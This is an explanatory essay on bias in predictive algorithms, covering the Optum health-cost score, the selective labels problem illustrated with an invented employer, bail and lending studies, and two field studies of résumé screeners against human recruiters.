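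More data might not have fixed the algorithm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that when the outcome variable is a biased proxy, an extra predictor can make a model worse. This happens if, after accounting for the other predictors, the new one is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. For example, people who live far from a hospital might be sicker than their records suggest and yet cost less. Adding distance to a model that predicts cost would then lower their scores even though they need more help.

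### Whether the doctors corrected it

Optum objected that its customers did not rely on the score alone. In a statement reported in full in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" and said the doctor's expertise was the most important element in choosing patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number from each band of scores but picked them at random within the band, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent. The doctors could have corrected much more of the skew than they did. These figures do not show whom the doctors would have chosen if they had never seen a score.

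### The work with Optum

The researchers contacted Optum only after finishing their study. The company repeated the analysis on a national set of 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried to correct the bias by replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the company's sample, predictors and training process. The excess fell 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. The trial used the company's records, so it shows how the scores would change but not whether any patient got better care. Some bias remained, which is unsurprising because cost was still part of the index.

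Mullainathan (2019), in *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*, a talk at a law conference, offered two theories for why the company had chosen cost. Insurers and hospitals may care more about money than health, or the builders may not have understood how much the two differ. He thought Optum's readiness to cooperate pointed to misunderstanding, and added that even health-policy researchers publish papers about health whose tables show dollars spent. The first theory may also be partly right, because hospitals had begun to sign contracts that made them bear some of the cost of care.

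### Are algorithms easier to fix than people?

In December 2019 Mullainathan, in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compared the hospital study with his name experiment. To measure employers' bias, he and Bertrand had spent months faxing fictitious résumés and waiting for calls. He and his colleagues measured the program's bias by feeding it data and comparing the results. The name experiment found bias on average but did not show which firms were at fault. Even a firm that knew it was biased would struggle to change its managers' minds, since implicit bias training seems to have a modest effect at best, but software "can be updated".

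Mullainathan is clearly right about detection in this case. On repair, he compares a prototype with the people in the name experiment, whom nobody had tried to change. The smaller gaps at firms with centralised recruiting suggest that an employer can also reduce bias by changing the procedures its recruiters follow, without changing their minds. Correcting the program also does not change the $1,801 gap in spending. Mullainathan accepts this, writing that better algorithms will not resolve deep structural bias.

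The repair also depended on information that outsiders rarely get. The researchers had the program's inputs and scores, knew its outcome variable, and could see what later happened to each patient. A customer can sometimes spot a problem with less. The Washington Post (2019) reports that a Massachusetts health system, where one of the researchers worked, mapped the highest scores, found them concentrated in Boston's affluent suburbs, and then used the tool only in a limited way. But a map could not have shown which outcome variable would work better.

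A better measure also has to exist before the target can be changed. The hospital already held diagnoses and laboratory results for these patients, regardless of their scores, whereas an employer has performance records only for the people it hired. Obermeyer said in *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (Nature, 2019) that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, but that "the hard part" is deciding which variable. When his group studied how an emergency department ranks arriving patients by urgency, physicians and nurses had to list the conditions they would not want to miss, which the team then translated into things it could find in the records.

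Even the number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows this using a national survey that recorded both past diabetes diagnoses and blood sugar measurements. Models trained on the diagnoses underestimated people's risk of diabetes. A hospital that switches from cost to diagnoses may still overlook people who rarely see a doctor. An employer's measures of work can be skewed too.

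*RISED* (2026), a framework for checking medical AI before use, requires a measure of need that does not depend on the outcome variable. Until one is available, a fairness check is only informative. The playbook tells organisations without such a measure to consider collecting new data and, if they cannot improve the algorithm, to suspend or abandon it. Mullainathan co-wrote the playbook, so his objection to scrapping biased tools applies to tools that can be repaired.

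The algorithm's owner also has to cooperate. Optum did, while publicly disputing the conclusions. Many other companies had such products, and a year later the health news site STAT found similar problems in several algorithms at hospitals across the country, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study* (2020).

### The product and the rules since 2019

It is unclear whether hospitals ever received a corrected Impact Pro. In his March 2019 talk, Mullainathan said the fix was already being scaled. The *Science* paper in October described a wider release as a goal, and in December he called the new version a prototype.

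On 25 October 2019 two New York regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that the program did not discriminate or stop using it. The company replied with a point nobody had disputed, that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". HSF Kramer's *NY DFS Issues Industry Letter on Health Outcomes and Disparities* (2022) records that one of the two agencies later sent health insurers a questionnaire about how they measure unequal outcomes between groups.

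Mullainathan's centre at the University of Chicago set up the Algorithmic Bias Initiative in November 2019 to help health systems check their tools, as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *How UChicago is using collaboration to eliminate medical AI bias*. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) returns to the same three outcome variables and offers an improved method for picking the least biased, using the records of only 1,024 patients, though someone must already have recorded the alternatives.

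In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that forbids health providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. The rule also requires providers to look for risky tools and reduce the risk, but as issued, this second duty covers only tools that use race, sex or a similar trait as a predictor, and Impact Pro did not use race.

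## Retraining on worker productivity: what the records can and cannot teach

An employer that retrains its model on measured productivity has no output records for the applicants it turned away, which is known as the selective labels problem. Recruiters pick the applicants they expect to do well, partly on unrecorded impressions, so the output of their hires is a poor guide to what the other applicants would have produced. The missing records would do little harm if recruiters picked people at random.

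Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that this gap in the records can even change the direction of a model's bias. Under some conditions, the more prejudiced the selectors were against a group, the more the model favours it. They call this bias reversal, and they call the commonly expected result, in which the model reproduces the selectors' prejudice, bias inheritance.

### Three outcome variables from the same records

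The invented employer from the worked example illustrates both results. High scorers of either sex would produce between 50 and 150 units, or 100 on average. The recruiters can foresee each person's output, and they hire men above 110 units but women only above 125. The firm now wants a screener that uses sex and the test result, and the firm's records allow three choices of outcome variable for the screener to predict.

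If the model predicts who was hired, it gives high-scoring men 0.40 and women 0.25. If it predicts output, using only people with output records, it gives men 130 and women 137.5. If the firm instead keeps every applicant and enters zero output for those it rejected, the model gives men 0.40 × 130 = 52 and women 0.25 × 137.5 = 34.4.

The next table shows how the women's scores change as the recruiters raise the bar for them. The men's scores stay at 0.40, 130 and 52.

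| Bar for women | Was hired | Output of those hired | Output, rejected counted as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, as for men | 0.40 | 130 | 52 |
| 125 | 0.25 | 137.5 | 34.4 |
| 140 | 0.10 | 145 | 14.5 |

More prejudice lowers the women's scores when the firm trains on hiring decisions or fills in missing output with zeros, and raises them when it trains on the output of the people it hired. Rambachan and Roth note that employers who automate hiring commonly train on the human decision, and that filling in missing outcomes with zeros is common in some medical applications.

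None of the three models gives the right answer, which is that high-scoring men and women are equally productive. The recruiters filled 1,700 places with high scorers. The model of past decisions would give all of those places to men, and the model of hired workers' output would give them all to women. Those women would average 100 units, compared with 132 for the recruiters' hires, because the model uses only sex and test result. The retrained screener would stop the discrimination against women, begin discriminating against men, and reduce the firm's output by nearly a quarter. This example exaggerates the loss, because no real recruiter foresees output perfectly. But a firm that replaces recruiters with a screener does lose any information that the recruiters could see and the records lack.

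### Why the direction changes

Rambachan and Roth's model has four ingredients. Y is a person's output, X the facts on record, U the facts that the selectors saw but did not record, and R equals 1 for the group they disfavour and 0 for everyone else. The selectors hire a person if

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c + τR,

where the left side is the output they expect from everything they know, c is the ordinary bar, and τ is the extra margin they demand from the disfavoured group. In the invented employer c is 110 and τ is 15. The paper sets the model out for police searches, where prejudice lowers the bar for searching Black pedestrians, and obtains the hiring version by changing the sign of τ.

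The theorem on bias reversal concerns E[Y | X, R = 1, S = 1], the average output of hired people from the disfavoured group who share the same recorded facts (S = 1 means hired). As τ rises, this average rises or stays the same, and the other group's average doesn't change. To prove it, write μ for the average output of all applicants in the group with those recorded facts, and V for how far the selectors expect one applicant to be above or below it. They hire the applicant if V ≥ c + τ − μ, so the average among those hired is

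μ + E[V | V ≥ c + τ − μ].

Raising τ removes people from the bottom of the hired group, so the average productivity of those who remain cannot fall. For women at the invented employer, μ is 100 and the cut-off for V is 25. Women above the cut-off average 37.5 units more than μ, or 137.5.

The theorems on bias inheritance use the same cut-off. Selectors hire the members of the group whose V is above c + τ − μ, so the share hired shrinks as τ rises. Counting rejected applicants as zero does not protect the group, because each person excluded by a higher bar changes from a positive number to zero. Prejudice therefore enters the outcome variable itself, whether the model predicts hiring or output with rejected applicants counted as zero. When the model predicts output among hired workers, prejudice affects only which workers are in the data.

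Bias reversal needs three conditions. First, the labels must be selective, meaning that the firm observes output only for the people it hired. If it knew everyone's output, it would find that both groups average 100. Second, the selectors must have used information that nobody recorded. If they had gone only by the test, the high scorers they hired would be typical, and their average output would match that of all high scorers. Third, the selectors must be taste-based discriminators, who, like Becker's prejudiced manager, demand an extra margin from one group but rank people correctly within each group. Rambachan and Roth prove that the result still holds when the selectors' judgement contains random error, provided the error meets a technical condition, which the normal distribution satisfies. They also assume that the firm measures output without bias.

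Their result is about which group the model favours, not how accurately it rates either group. The model overrates men by 30 units and women by 37.5, and the error for women grows with the recruiters' prejudice. They also point out that the mechanism can work against a group that recruiters have helped. If the invented employer had lowered the bar for women to 95 to hire more of them, its female hires would average 122.5, and the retrained model would rank women below men.

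The scores of 130 and 137.5 are the same averages that Becker's outcome test compares, so the model shares the test's weakness. In the earlier case where women ranged from 70 to 170 units and faced the same bar as men, the model would score women 10 units above men, although the real difference is 20.

Employers may not be allowed to use sex as a predictor. Without it, the invented employer's retrained model gives every high scorer 132, and the reversal disappears. It partly returns if one woman in five lists a women's society and membership is unrelated to output. High scorers who list one then get 137.5 and the others about 132, so listing a society, which lowered a woman's score in the model of past decisions, now raises it. Rambachan and Roth show that leaving out an applicant's group changes nothing if the other facts reveal it completely. If those facts reveal it only in part, more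 prejudice can move the gap between the groups in either direction.

### The simulation on police stops

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorems with records of New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only searches of African Americans and non-Hispanic whites. They treated age, sex, build, place and time as the information a data scientist would have, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, as information that only the officer had.

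They used half of the searches to train a model to predict who was carrying contraband, with the officer's reason as an input. In the other half, they used its predictions to decide which searches to keep and which to treat as if they had never happened. They simulated different degrees of prejudice by setting a lower bar for African Americans, always keeping half of these searches but varying the African American share of those kept from 80 to 95 per cent. They then trained new models on the resulting data without the officer's reason.

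As the simulated officers became more prejudiced, the model trained on what the searches found placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. The models trained on the decision to search, or on finds with unsearched people counted as carrying nothing, placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the effect can appear in realistic data with an ordinary statistical method. It is not evidence that real officers or recruiters are prejudiced in this way, because the researchers built in the prejudice using their own threshold rule.

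### Recruiters who hire the wrong women

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case with the opposite result. A manager feels threatened by women who are "too competent", so he hires women only if they interview below average. If interviews help predict performance, the women he hires will perform worse than those he rejects, and a model trained on their output will underrate women.

Suppose the invented employer's recruiters, like him, take the bottom quarter of the high-scoring women, who would produce 50 to 75 units. The retrained model then gives women a score of 62.5 and men 130. In a less extreme case, the recruiters can judge men but can't tell productive women from unproductive ones, so they in effect hire a quarter of the women at random. The model then scores women correctly, at 100, but the men's score is still inflated, so women still rank lower. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that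 stereotypes, or noisier judgements of one group, may lead to different conclusions from theirs.

In every row of the next table, high-scoring men and women are equally productive and the model gives men 130.

| How the recruiters choose among high-scoring women | Share hired | Retrained model's score for women |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bar, 95 | 55% | 122.5 |
| Same bar as men, 110 | 40% | 130 |
| Higher bar, 125 | 25% | 137.5 |
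| A quarter at random | 25% | 100 |
| The worst quarter | 25% | 62.5 |

The direction of the error therefore depends on how the recruiters were biased. The hiring rates don't show this, because they are the same in the last three rows. The output figures don't show it either, since women's output could also be 62.5 if the firm's female applicants really were weak. A director who saw that figure might well decide that the recruiters had been right to hire so few women.

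### Groups with few or no records

If the recruiters never hire women, the firm has no records of women's productivity for retraining the model. If the model uses sex as a predictor, it then has no basis for scoring women. If sex is left out, it scores them as if the men's records described them, which may or may not be true. Having a handful of records for a group helps only slightly. If the firm has hired five high-scoring women, luck alone would typically move their average output by about 3 units, almost half of the gap between 130 and 137.5.

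De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often don't help. They propose filling some of the gaps in the data by recording a bad outcome for the kinds of case that several experts consistently reject. That may be reasonable for doctors, but recruiters who share a prejudice also agree with one another, and the method would then record their prejudice as performance data. Cowgill (2020) concludes in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* that a model can remove past selectors' bias only if their decisions were noisy enough, because inconsistency lets in some people who would otherwise have left no record.

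Retraining again on the people the new screener picked would correct some errors and leave others. For example, the firm whose model gives women 62.5 fills its places with high-scoring men, chosen on the test alone, and finds that they average 100, not 130. The next model lowers the men's score to 100, still above 62.5, so the firm again hires no women and never discovers that it underrated them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of the same problem, in which the model accepts only one kind of applicant and everyone it accepts succeeds. Each round of training on these successes favours a more extreme model, up to the limit the designer set, because the records contain no evidence against it.

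### Extrapolating from strict and lenient recruiters

An employer whose recruiters differ in strictness can try to estimate how productive the rejected applicants would have been. In the worked example, the strict recruiter hired 20 per cent of the high-scoring women, who averaged 140 units, and the lenient one hired 30 per cent, who averaged 135. The average therefore falls by 5 units for each additional 10 per cent of applicants hired. If the trend continued, a recruiter who hired every high-scoring woman would get an average of 100. The men's figures (35 per cent at 132.5, 45 per cent at 127.5) also lead to 100, which is the correct average for both groups.

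*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull 2024, published in an economics journal in June 2025) applies this idea to bail in New York City. The courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, and the outcome studied is misconduct, meaning that a defendant fails to appear in court or is rearrested. If a "supremely lenient" judge released almost everyone, the misconduct rate among the defendants she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper estimates that rate by extending the trend from the judges who release the most defendants.

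The correction reduced the model's average squared error by about 12.5 per cent but hardly changed the racial gap. A conventional model, trained on released defendants without race as an input, gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Most of the predictors contributed to this gap. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same risk. The gap closed only when the economists also subtracted these differences from the predictors.

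The New York bail results are a useful check on the theory, because Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) use bail as their example of reversal in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*. They argue that judges who apply a stricter standard to Black defendants release only the safer ones, and that a model would learn this from the records. In New York, 34 per cent of released Black defendants and 27 per cent of released white defendants went on to commit misconduct, and the conventional model disfavoured Black defendants. These results are compatible with the theorem, which compares a model trained on prejudiced selectors' records with one trained on fair selectors' records. It doesn't imply that the model will favour the group that faced prejudice, particularly when the model can't use race and past bias has affected the predictors.

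Employers would find the method harder to use than courts do. New York's judges released 72 per cent of defendants on average, and some released 85 per cent or more, so the trend had to be extended only a short way to reach 100 per cent. The invented employer has to extend its trend from 30 per cent to 100, and it gets the right answer only because output is spread evenly. With the uneven spread from the worked example, in which only a quarter of the high-scoring women would produce more than 110 units, the strict recruiter's women would average 143 and the lenient recruiter's 132.6. Extending that trend would give an average of about 60 for all high-scoring women, but the true average is 94.

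The method also assumes that recruiters affect output only by deciding whom to hire. This assumption fails if they later train or manage their own hires. But Arnold and colleagues don't need the lenient recruiter to accept everyone the strict one would.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, who presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2025, use the same kind of variation with a different assumption, and name hiring as one application. For applicants with the same recorded facts, they estimate the chance of an outcome as

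Cov(DY, Z) ÷ Cov(D, Z),

where D is 1 if the person was selected, Y is the outcome, Z identifies the decision-maker, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. With two recruiters and output in place of a yes-or-no outcome, this is the calculation that recovered the two hiring bars in the worked example. For the invented employer's women it gives 125, although their true average is 100. The formula is correct only if the applicants whose fate depends on which recruiter they get are no better or worse than others with the same recorded facts. In the invented firm they are the women between 120 and 130, who are much better than average. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula works only under this assumption, which they call overly strong, and they derive a range of possible values for when it fails. The same records therefore give 100 on one assumption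 and 125 on the other, and nothing in the records shows the firm which to believe.

### Hiring some applicants at random

A firm can avoid such assumptions by hiring a few people regardless of its recruiters' opinions. Arnold and colleagues describe this as the idealised experiment that their method tries to imitate. The invented employer could give 100 of its 1,700 places to 50 high-scoring men and 50 high-scoring women chosen at random, who would produce about 100 units each on average. If they replaced the firm's weakest hires, men who produce just under 112, output would fall by about 12 units per place, which adds up to half a per cent of the firm's total.

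The information would be rough. Luck would typically move the average of 50 such people by about 4 units, and the gap between the two groups' averages by about 6, so the firm might need several hundred random hires to be confident that men and women are equally productive. It would also have to analyse the random hires separately or give them extra weight, because adding them to the other 1,600 would barely change the averages. Random hiring would be much riskier in jobs where a bad worker can do serious harm.

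An Asian lender went much further and approved every applicant for a time, which showed whether people its staff would have refused repaid their loans. In *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimated that the staff favoured women, partly out of preference and partly because of beliefs about who repays. Machine-learning models reduced both biases, and removing the staff's bias from the training data also helped. The lender could afford the experiment because the loans averaged about $450, but an employer can hardly hire everyone who applies.

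Cheaper designs limit how far the firm departs from its usual standard. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) studies a firm that sets an admission threshold for each group, updates the thresholds as results come in, and limits how much it explores. Its main analysis assumes that the firm needs to learn only one unknown number about the distribution of each group's applicants, which is a strong assumption about people it has rarely hired.

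### Putting limits on the unseen outcomes

The remaining option is to treat the rejected applicants' output as unknown and calculate how much it could change the averages. If the invented employer knows only that every applicant would produce between 50 and 150 units, the average is between 72 and 147 for high-scoring women and between 82 and 142 for high-scoring men. These ranges reflect what the employer knows, but they are too wide to rank the two groups.

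Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow the ranges by limiting how far unselected people may differ from selected people with the same recorded facts. Their method is for yes-or-no outcomes, but the idea also applies to output. Suppose rejected applicants would have produced d units less than hired ones, with the same d for both sexes. High-scoring women then average 137.5 − 0.75d and high-scoring men 130 − 0.6d. Women have the higher average if d is below 50, and men do if it is above 50. Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold the "breakdown" level. An employer can't measure d, but it can ask its managers whether a difference of 50 units is believable.

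Researchers tried the method on personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. A credit score seemed to be more accurate for people with higher incomes, and the researchers calculated how large the hidden differences between funded and unfunded applicants would have to be for that disparity to disappear. Different assumptions also changed which applicants their models rated as risky, enough to affect who would get a loan.

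Several papers extend this approach. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that a fairness measure computed only on accepted people is a flawed training target, and fills in the missing outcomes with predictions from a second model. A second model trained naively on the invented employer's hires would also predict 137.5 for the rejected women, so it would need better information than the first. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates the range of worst-case losses that the visible outcomes allow, and identifies where collecting more outcomes would narrow that range. An employer could use such a result to decide which applicants to hire as an experiment.

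Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a firm can improve its screener without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' selection rates are. They show that the records are sometimes enough to construct a different screener that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, however the rejected applicants would have performed. This could happen if a firm had hired most of the applicants of some type, in both groups, and most of those hired had done badly. Rejecting that type would reduce mistakes even if all the applicants it had not hired would have done well. An employer that hires one applicant in five will have fewer such cases, because its records contain the fewest outcomes for the types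 of people it usually turns away.

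## Two résumé screeners tested against human recruiters

An employer deciding whether to keep a screener needs to know whether it does better than the recruiters it would replace, since both may be wrong. Two studies at large firms give the fullest comparisons. Both used screeners that predicted how applicants would fare in the firm's interviews. Interview results are still human judgements, but interviewers made them, not the recruiters who had first sorted the résumés.

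### A random draw for software engineers

Cowgill, an economist at Columbia University, ran his experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers for one of its locations. Human screeners read the applications and chose whom to interview, and employees then interviewed those people, often once by phone and then several times in person. The company had built a model from several hundred thousand applications received over the previous four years. Its predictors were the colleges, degrees, grades, former employers, job titles, and skills listed on each résumé, and how often each word appeared. There were more than a million predictors, and training kept only the useful ones. Models of this kind generally leave out names and demographic data.

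The outcome variable was whether the applicant received an offer. The company counted applicants who never had an interview as failures, along with those who failed one. In Rambachan and Roth's analysis, entering zero for rejected applicants in this way passes the selectors' prejudice on to a model. Cowgill himself calls the model "econometrically naive".

The model scored about 40,000 new applications over roughly a year, and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of an offer. Half of these 800, chosen at random, got an interview automatically. The other half went to the human screeners as usual, along with everyone the model had scored lower. The interviewers did not know about the experiment, and the database recorded automatic interviews as if a screener had approved them.

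The screeners would have interviewed many of the 800 anyway. Of the applicants left to them, they chose about half, and about a fifth withdrew. They rejected the remaining 30 per cent or so, usually for lack of qualifications, although the model had scored these people highly. For every 100 applicants in each half, the automatic interviews therefore led to about 30 extra interviews and about 11 extra offers, so 37 per cent of the extra people interviewed passed. The worked example used the same calculation to compare strict and lenient recruiters, and here the random draw takes the place of the lenient recruiter.

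These extra people were 14 per cent more likely to pass than applicants whom both the model and the screeners approved. They accepted 87 per cent of their offers, a rate 15 to 18 per cent higher than the comparison groups', and were 12 per cent less likely to show signs of a competing offer when negotiating pay. Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day than engineers picked by the screeners. Interviewers rated them no higher on general aptitude, but higher on leadership and cultural fit, which people often assume they can judge better than software can.

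The gains came from applicants whom human screeners tended to pass over: graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people with no referral, no previous experience or no time at a competitor. The company also hired more women and members of racial minorities.

By these proportions, about 120 people got an interview only because of the draw, and about 40 of them joined the company, so the productivity result is based on a few dozen engineers. Lines of code are also a crude measure of productivity, since a good engineer may solve a problem with fewer lines. But the company did not reward people for writing more, and colleagues reviewed every contribution, so engineers had little reason to pad their code.

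The design also made it easy for neglected groups to gain. The draw granted interviews without taking any away from candidates the screeners wanted, and the company had no fixed number of posts and made an offer to everyone who passed. An employer with a limited number of interviews would have to drop some of its recruiters' choices to make room for the model's. In a separate comparison, Cowgill limited the model to as many interviews as the screeners had, and its advantage grew.

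The company also asked screeners about the applicants in the automatic half, this time telling them that the software had recommended an interview. They agreed in 85 per cent of cases, excluding applicants who had withdrawn, whereas screeners who did not know of the recommendation approved 60 per cent. Adding the screeners' ratings to the model's score did not improve the prediction of who would pass. An employer that relies on its staff to catch the model's mistakes should expect them mostly to agree with it.

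### How inconsistent screeners help

Surprisingly, the model did better than the screeners whose records it was trained on, including for the people they neglected. Cowgill's explanation is that the screeners were inconsistent as well as biased. A screener who normally rejects graduates of little-known colleges will sometimes let one through, because of a good mood or a quiet afternoon. The interview then shows how such a person does, so each exception works as a small unplanned experiment. Differences between screeners provide the same kind of evidence if applications reach them at random.

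Suppose a firm has to choose, for each interview, between a graduate of a famous college and a graduate of an unknown one. Graduates of unknown colleges would pass the interview 60 per cent of the time and graduates of famous colleges 30 per cent, but the screeners prefer famous colleges. Let *q* be the share of interviews they give to graduates of unknown colleges. A model trained like the company's, which counted everyone not interviewed as a zero, scores graduates of unknown colleges at *q* × 0.6 and graduates of famous colleges at (1 − *q*) × 0.3. The firm then always interviews the person with the higher score.

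| Interviews screeners give to unknown colleges | Score, unknown college | Score, famous college | Pass rate, screeners' choices | Pass rate, model's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 42% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 36% | 30% |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 30% |

In the first row, the screeners are biased but inconsistent, and the model corrects them. In the last row, they always follow their bias, and the model copies them exactly. The middle row is the dangerous case because the model does worse than the screeners. They make the right choice a fifth of the time by accident, while the model never does because it is perfectly consistent.

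The model gets the answer right when *q* is above p₀ ÷ (p₀ + p₁), where p₁ is the better group's pass rate and p₀ the other's. Here that threshold is one-third. The model fails when screeners are strongly prejudiced and rarely inconsistent, because both push *q* down. But the threshold falls as the gap between the groups widens. If the pass rates were 90 and 10 per cent, screeners would need to choose the better group just more than a tenth of the time. Cowgill draws the hopeful conclusion that the prejudices that harm an employer most are the easiest to correct, as long as its screeners sometimes depart from them.

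Even when the correction works, it is incomplete. In the first row, the model scores the unknown-college graduates one-third higher than the others, although they are twice as likely to pass. Cowgill proves that the scores would be undistorted only if the screeners had chosen at random. He also considers interviewers who share the screeners' prejudice. In the first row, the model would go back to favoring famous colleges if the interviewers wrongly failed more than a quarter of the unknown-college graduates who deserved to pass. If they failed more than half, no amount of inconsistency among the screeners would help.

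The argument depends on the lapses being unrelated to merit. If the screeners let through only those unknown-college graduates with an impressive portfolio, the interview results would make the whole group look stronger than it is. An employer's records probably include both exceptions unrelated to merit and exceptions based on it, and nothing in the records distinguishes them.

A model trained on erratic decisions will also do badly on the usual test against held-out records, because lapses are unpredictable. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) points out that engineers who drop projects with a poor fit will therefore avoid the settings where a model could reduce bias most. He advises regulators to look instead for settings with high bias and low noise, where a model trained on past decisions would fit well. He also suspects that experts' decisions make poor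 training data, since research suggests that experts are more consistent than novices and may be more biased.

Another of his results concerns audits of hiring software. Suppose that screeners interview 5 per cent of applicants without experience and 20 per cent of the rest, and that a model would interview 10 per cent and 20 per cent. An auditor who deletes the experience from an application will see the score drop and conclude that the model penalises the inexperienced. That is correct, but replacing the screeners with the model would also double inexperienced applicants' chance of an interview. In the experiment, the model often gave a characteristic a negative weight while raising the chances of applicants who had it, or the reverse.

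Cowgill's evidence for his explanation is weaker than his evidence for the result. He reports that the strongest effects came from applicants whom screeners seldom chose but judged inconsistently, as his theory predicts. But the "Role of Noise" section of the March 2020 draft is empty, so readers can't check how he measured inconsistency or how large the difference was.

Once an employer lets such a model make the decisions, the accidental experiments stop, and later models can learn only from that model's choices. Cowgill mentions deliberate experiments as a more efficient source of the same information.

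### A screener that looks for what it has not seen

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman built a screener that deliberately experiments. They had records of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company in the United States for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on the application alone. About 90 per cent of the interviews that followed did not lead to a hire, and every interview took skilled employees away from their own work.

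The economists defined a good applicant as one who would be hired if interviewed, meaning that the interviewers would vote for an offer and the applicant would accept it. They admit that this definition leaves room for the interviewers' biases, but they could use it to test whether a model would find more of the people the company itself wants. They trained their models only on applicants who had been interviewed, and did not count the others as people who would have been turned down or declined an offer.

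The economists' ordinary model estimates each applicant's chance of being hired, and the company would interview those with the highest estimates. The exploring model adds a bonus to the same estimate for applicants whose records are unlike those already in the data. After every 100 applicants, the economists retrained both models on the results for the applicants each had selected. The ordinary model could therefore also learn from experience, but only the exploring model selected applicants partly to gather new information.

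A simplified case with one recorded fact about each applicant shows how the bonus works. Suppose a firm has interviewed 1,000 people. Of the 950 who had not attended a community college, it hired 114, or 12 per cent. Of the 50 who had, it hired four, or 8 per cent. The ordinary model scores the two groups 0.12 and 0.08, so the firm stops interviewing people from community colleges as long as it has enough other applicants. But four hires out of 50 is weak evidence of a lower rate, because a group with a true rate of 15 per cent would produce four or fewer about one time in nine.

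The exploring model's score is

estimated chance + 1.96 × √((x − x̄)² ÷ V),

where x is 1 for someone who attended a community college and 0 for anyone else, x̄ is the average of x in the records, and V is the sum of the squared differences between each person's x and that average. The multiplier 1.96 is the one that statisticians use for a 95 per cent confidence interval. Here x̄ is 0.05 and V is 47.5. The bonus is 0.27 for applicants from community colleges and 0.01 for the others, which gives total scores of 0.35 and 0.13. The firm therefore interviews the community-college applicants first.

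The bonus shrinks as results come in. If the firm keeps hiring 8 per cent of the community-college applicants it interviews, both groups will score 0.16 once it has records for about 450 of them, and after that the model will favour the others again. If the rate turns out to be 15 per cent, the firm has found a better source of employees that the ordinary model would have missed. The real model applies the same formula to all its predictors at once, so an applicant can get a bonus for an unusual education, work history or location as well as for belonging to a group with few records.

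The economists ran both models on the applications from January 2018 onwards, letting each choose as many people as the recruiters had:

| | Recruiters | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of those interviewed who are hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 per cent of the applicants. Compared with the recruiters, the ordinary model tripled the rate at which interviews led to hires but more than halved the number of Black and Hispanic people invited. The exploring model had a slightly lower hire rate than the ordinary one, but it invited more than twice as many Black and Hispanic people as the recruiters did. Most of that increase came from a fall in the Asian share of invitations, from 57 to 43 per cent, while the white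 share hardly changed. Both models chose more women than the recruiters had.

The economists also had the models predict offers instead of hires, so that the results would not depend on whether applicants accept. Less than 2 per cent of the ordinary model's choices were still Black or Hispanic, compared with about 15 per cent of the exploring model's. A 2020 draft of *Hiring as Exploration* also reports results for a version of the ordinary model that was trained once and never updated. About 2 per cent of its choices were Black or Hispanic, and an estimated 15 per cent of all its choices would have been hired.

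### Estimating interviews that never happened

The 10 per cent in the table was observed, but the 32 and 27 per cent are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the models chose. This is the selective labels problem again, one stage earlier in the hiring process. *Hiring as Exploration* approaches it in three ways.

The simplest test was to check whether, among people who were interviewed, those with higher scores were hired more often. They were, for both models. To compare this with the recruiters, the economists trained another model to predict whom the recruiters would interview, and used its score as a stand-in for their opinion. That score had almost no correlation with who was hired, and the slight correlation was negative. When the stand-in and the ordinary model favoured different people, the company had hired 17 to 20 per cent of the ordinary model's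 favourites and 5 to 8 per cent of the stand-in's. This comparison misses any value recruiters add by rejecting hopeless applicants, who never reach the sample.

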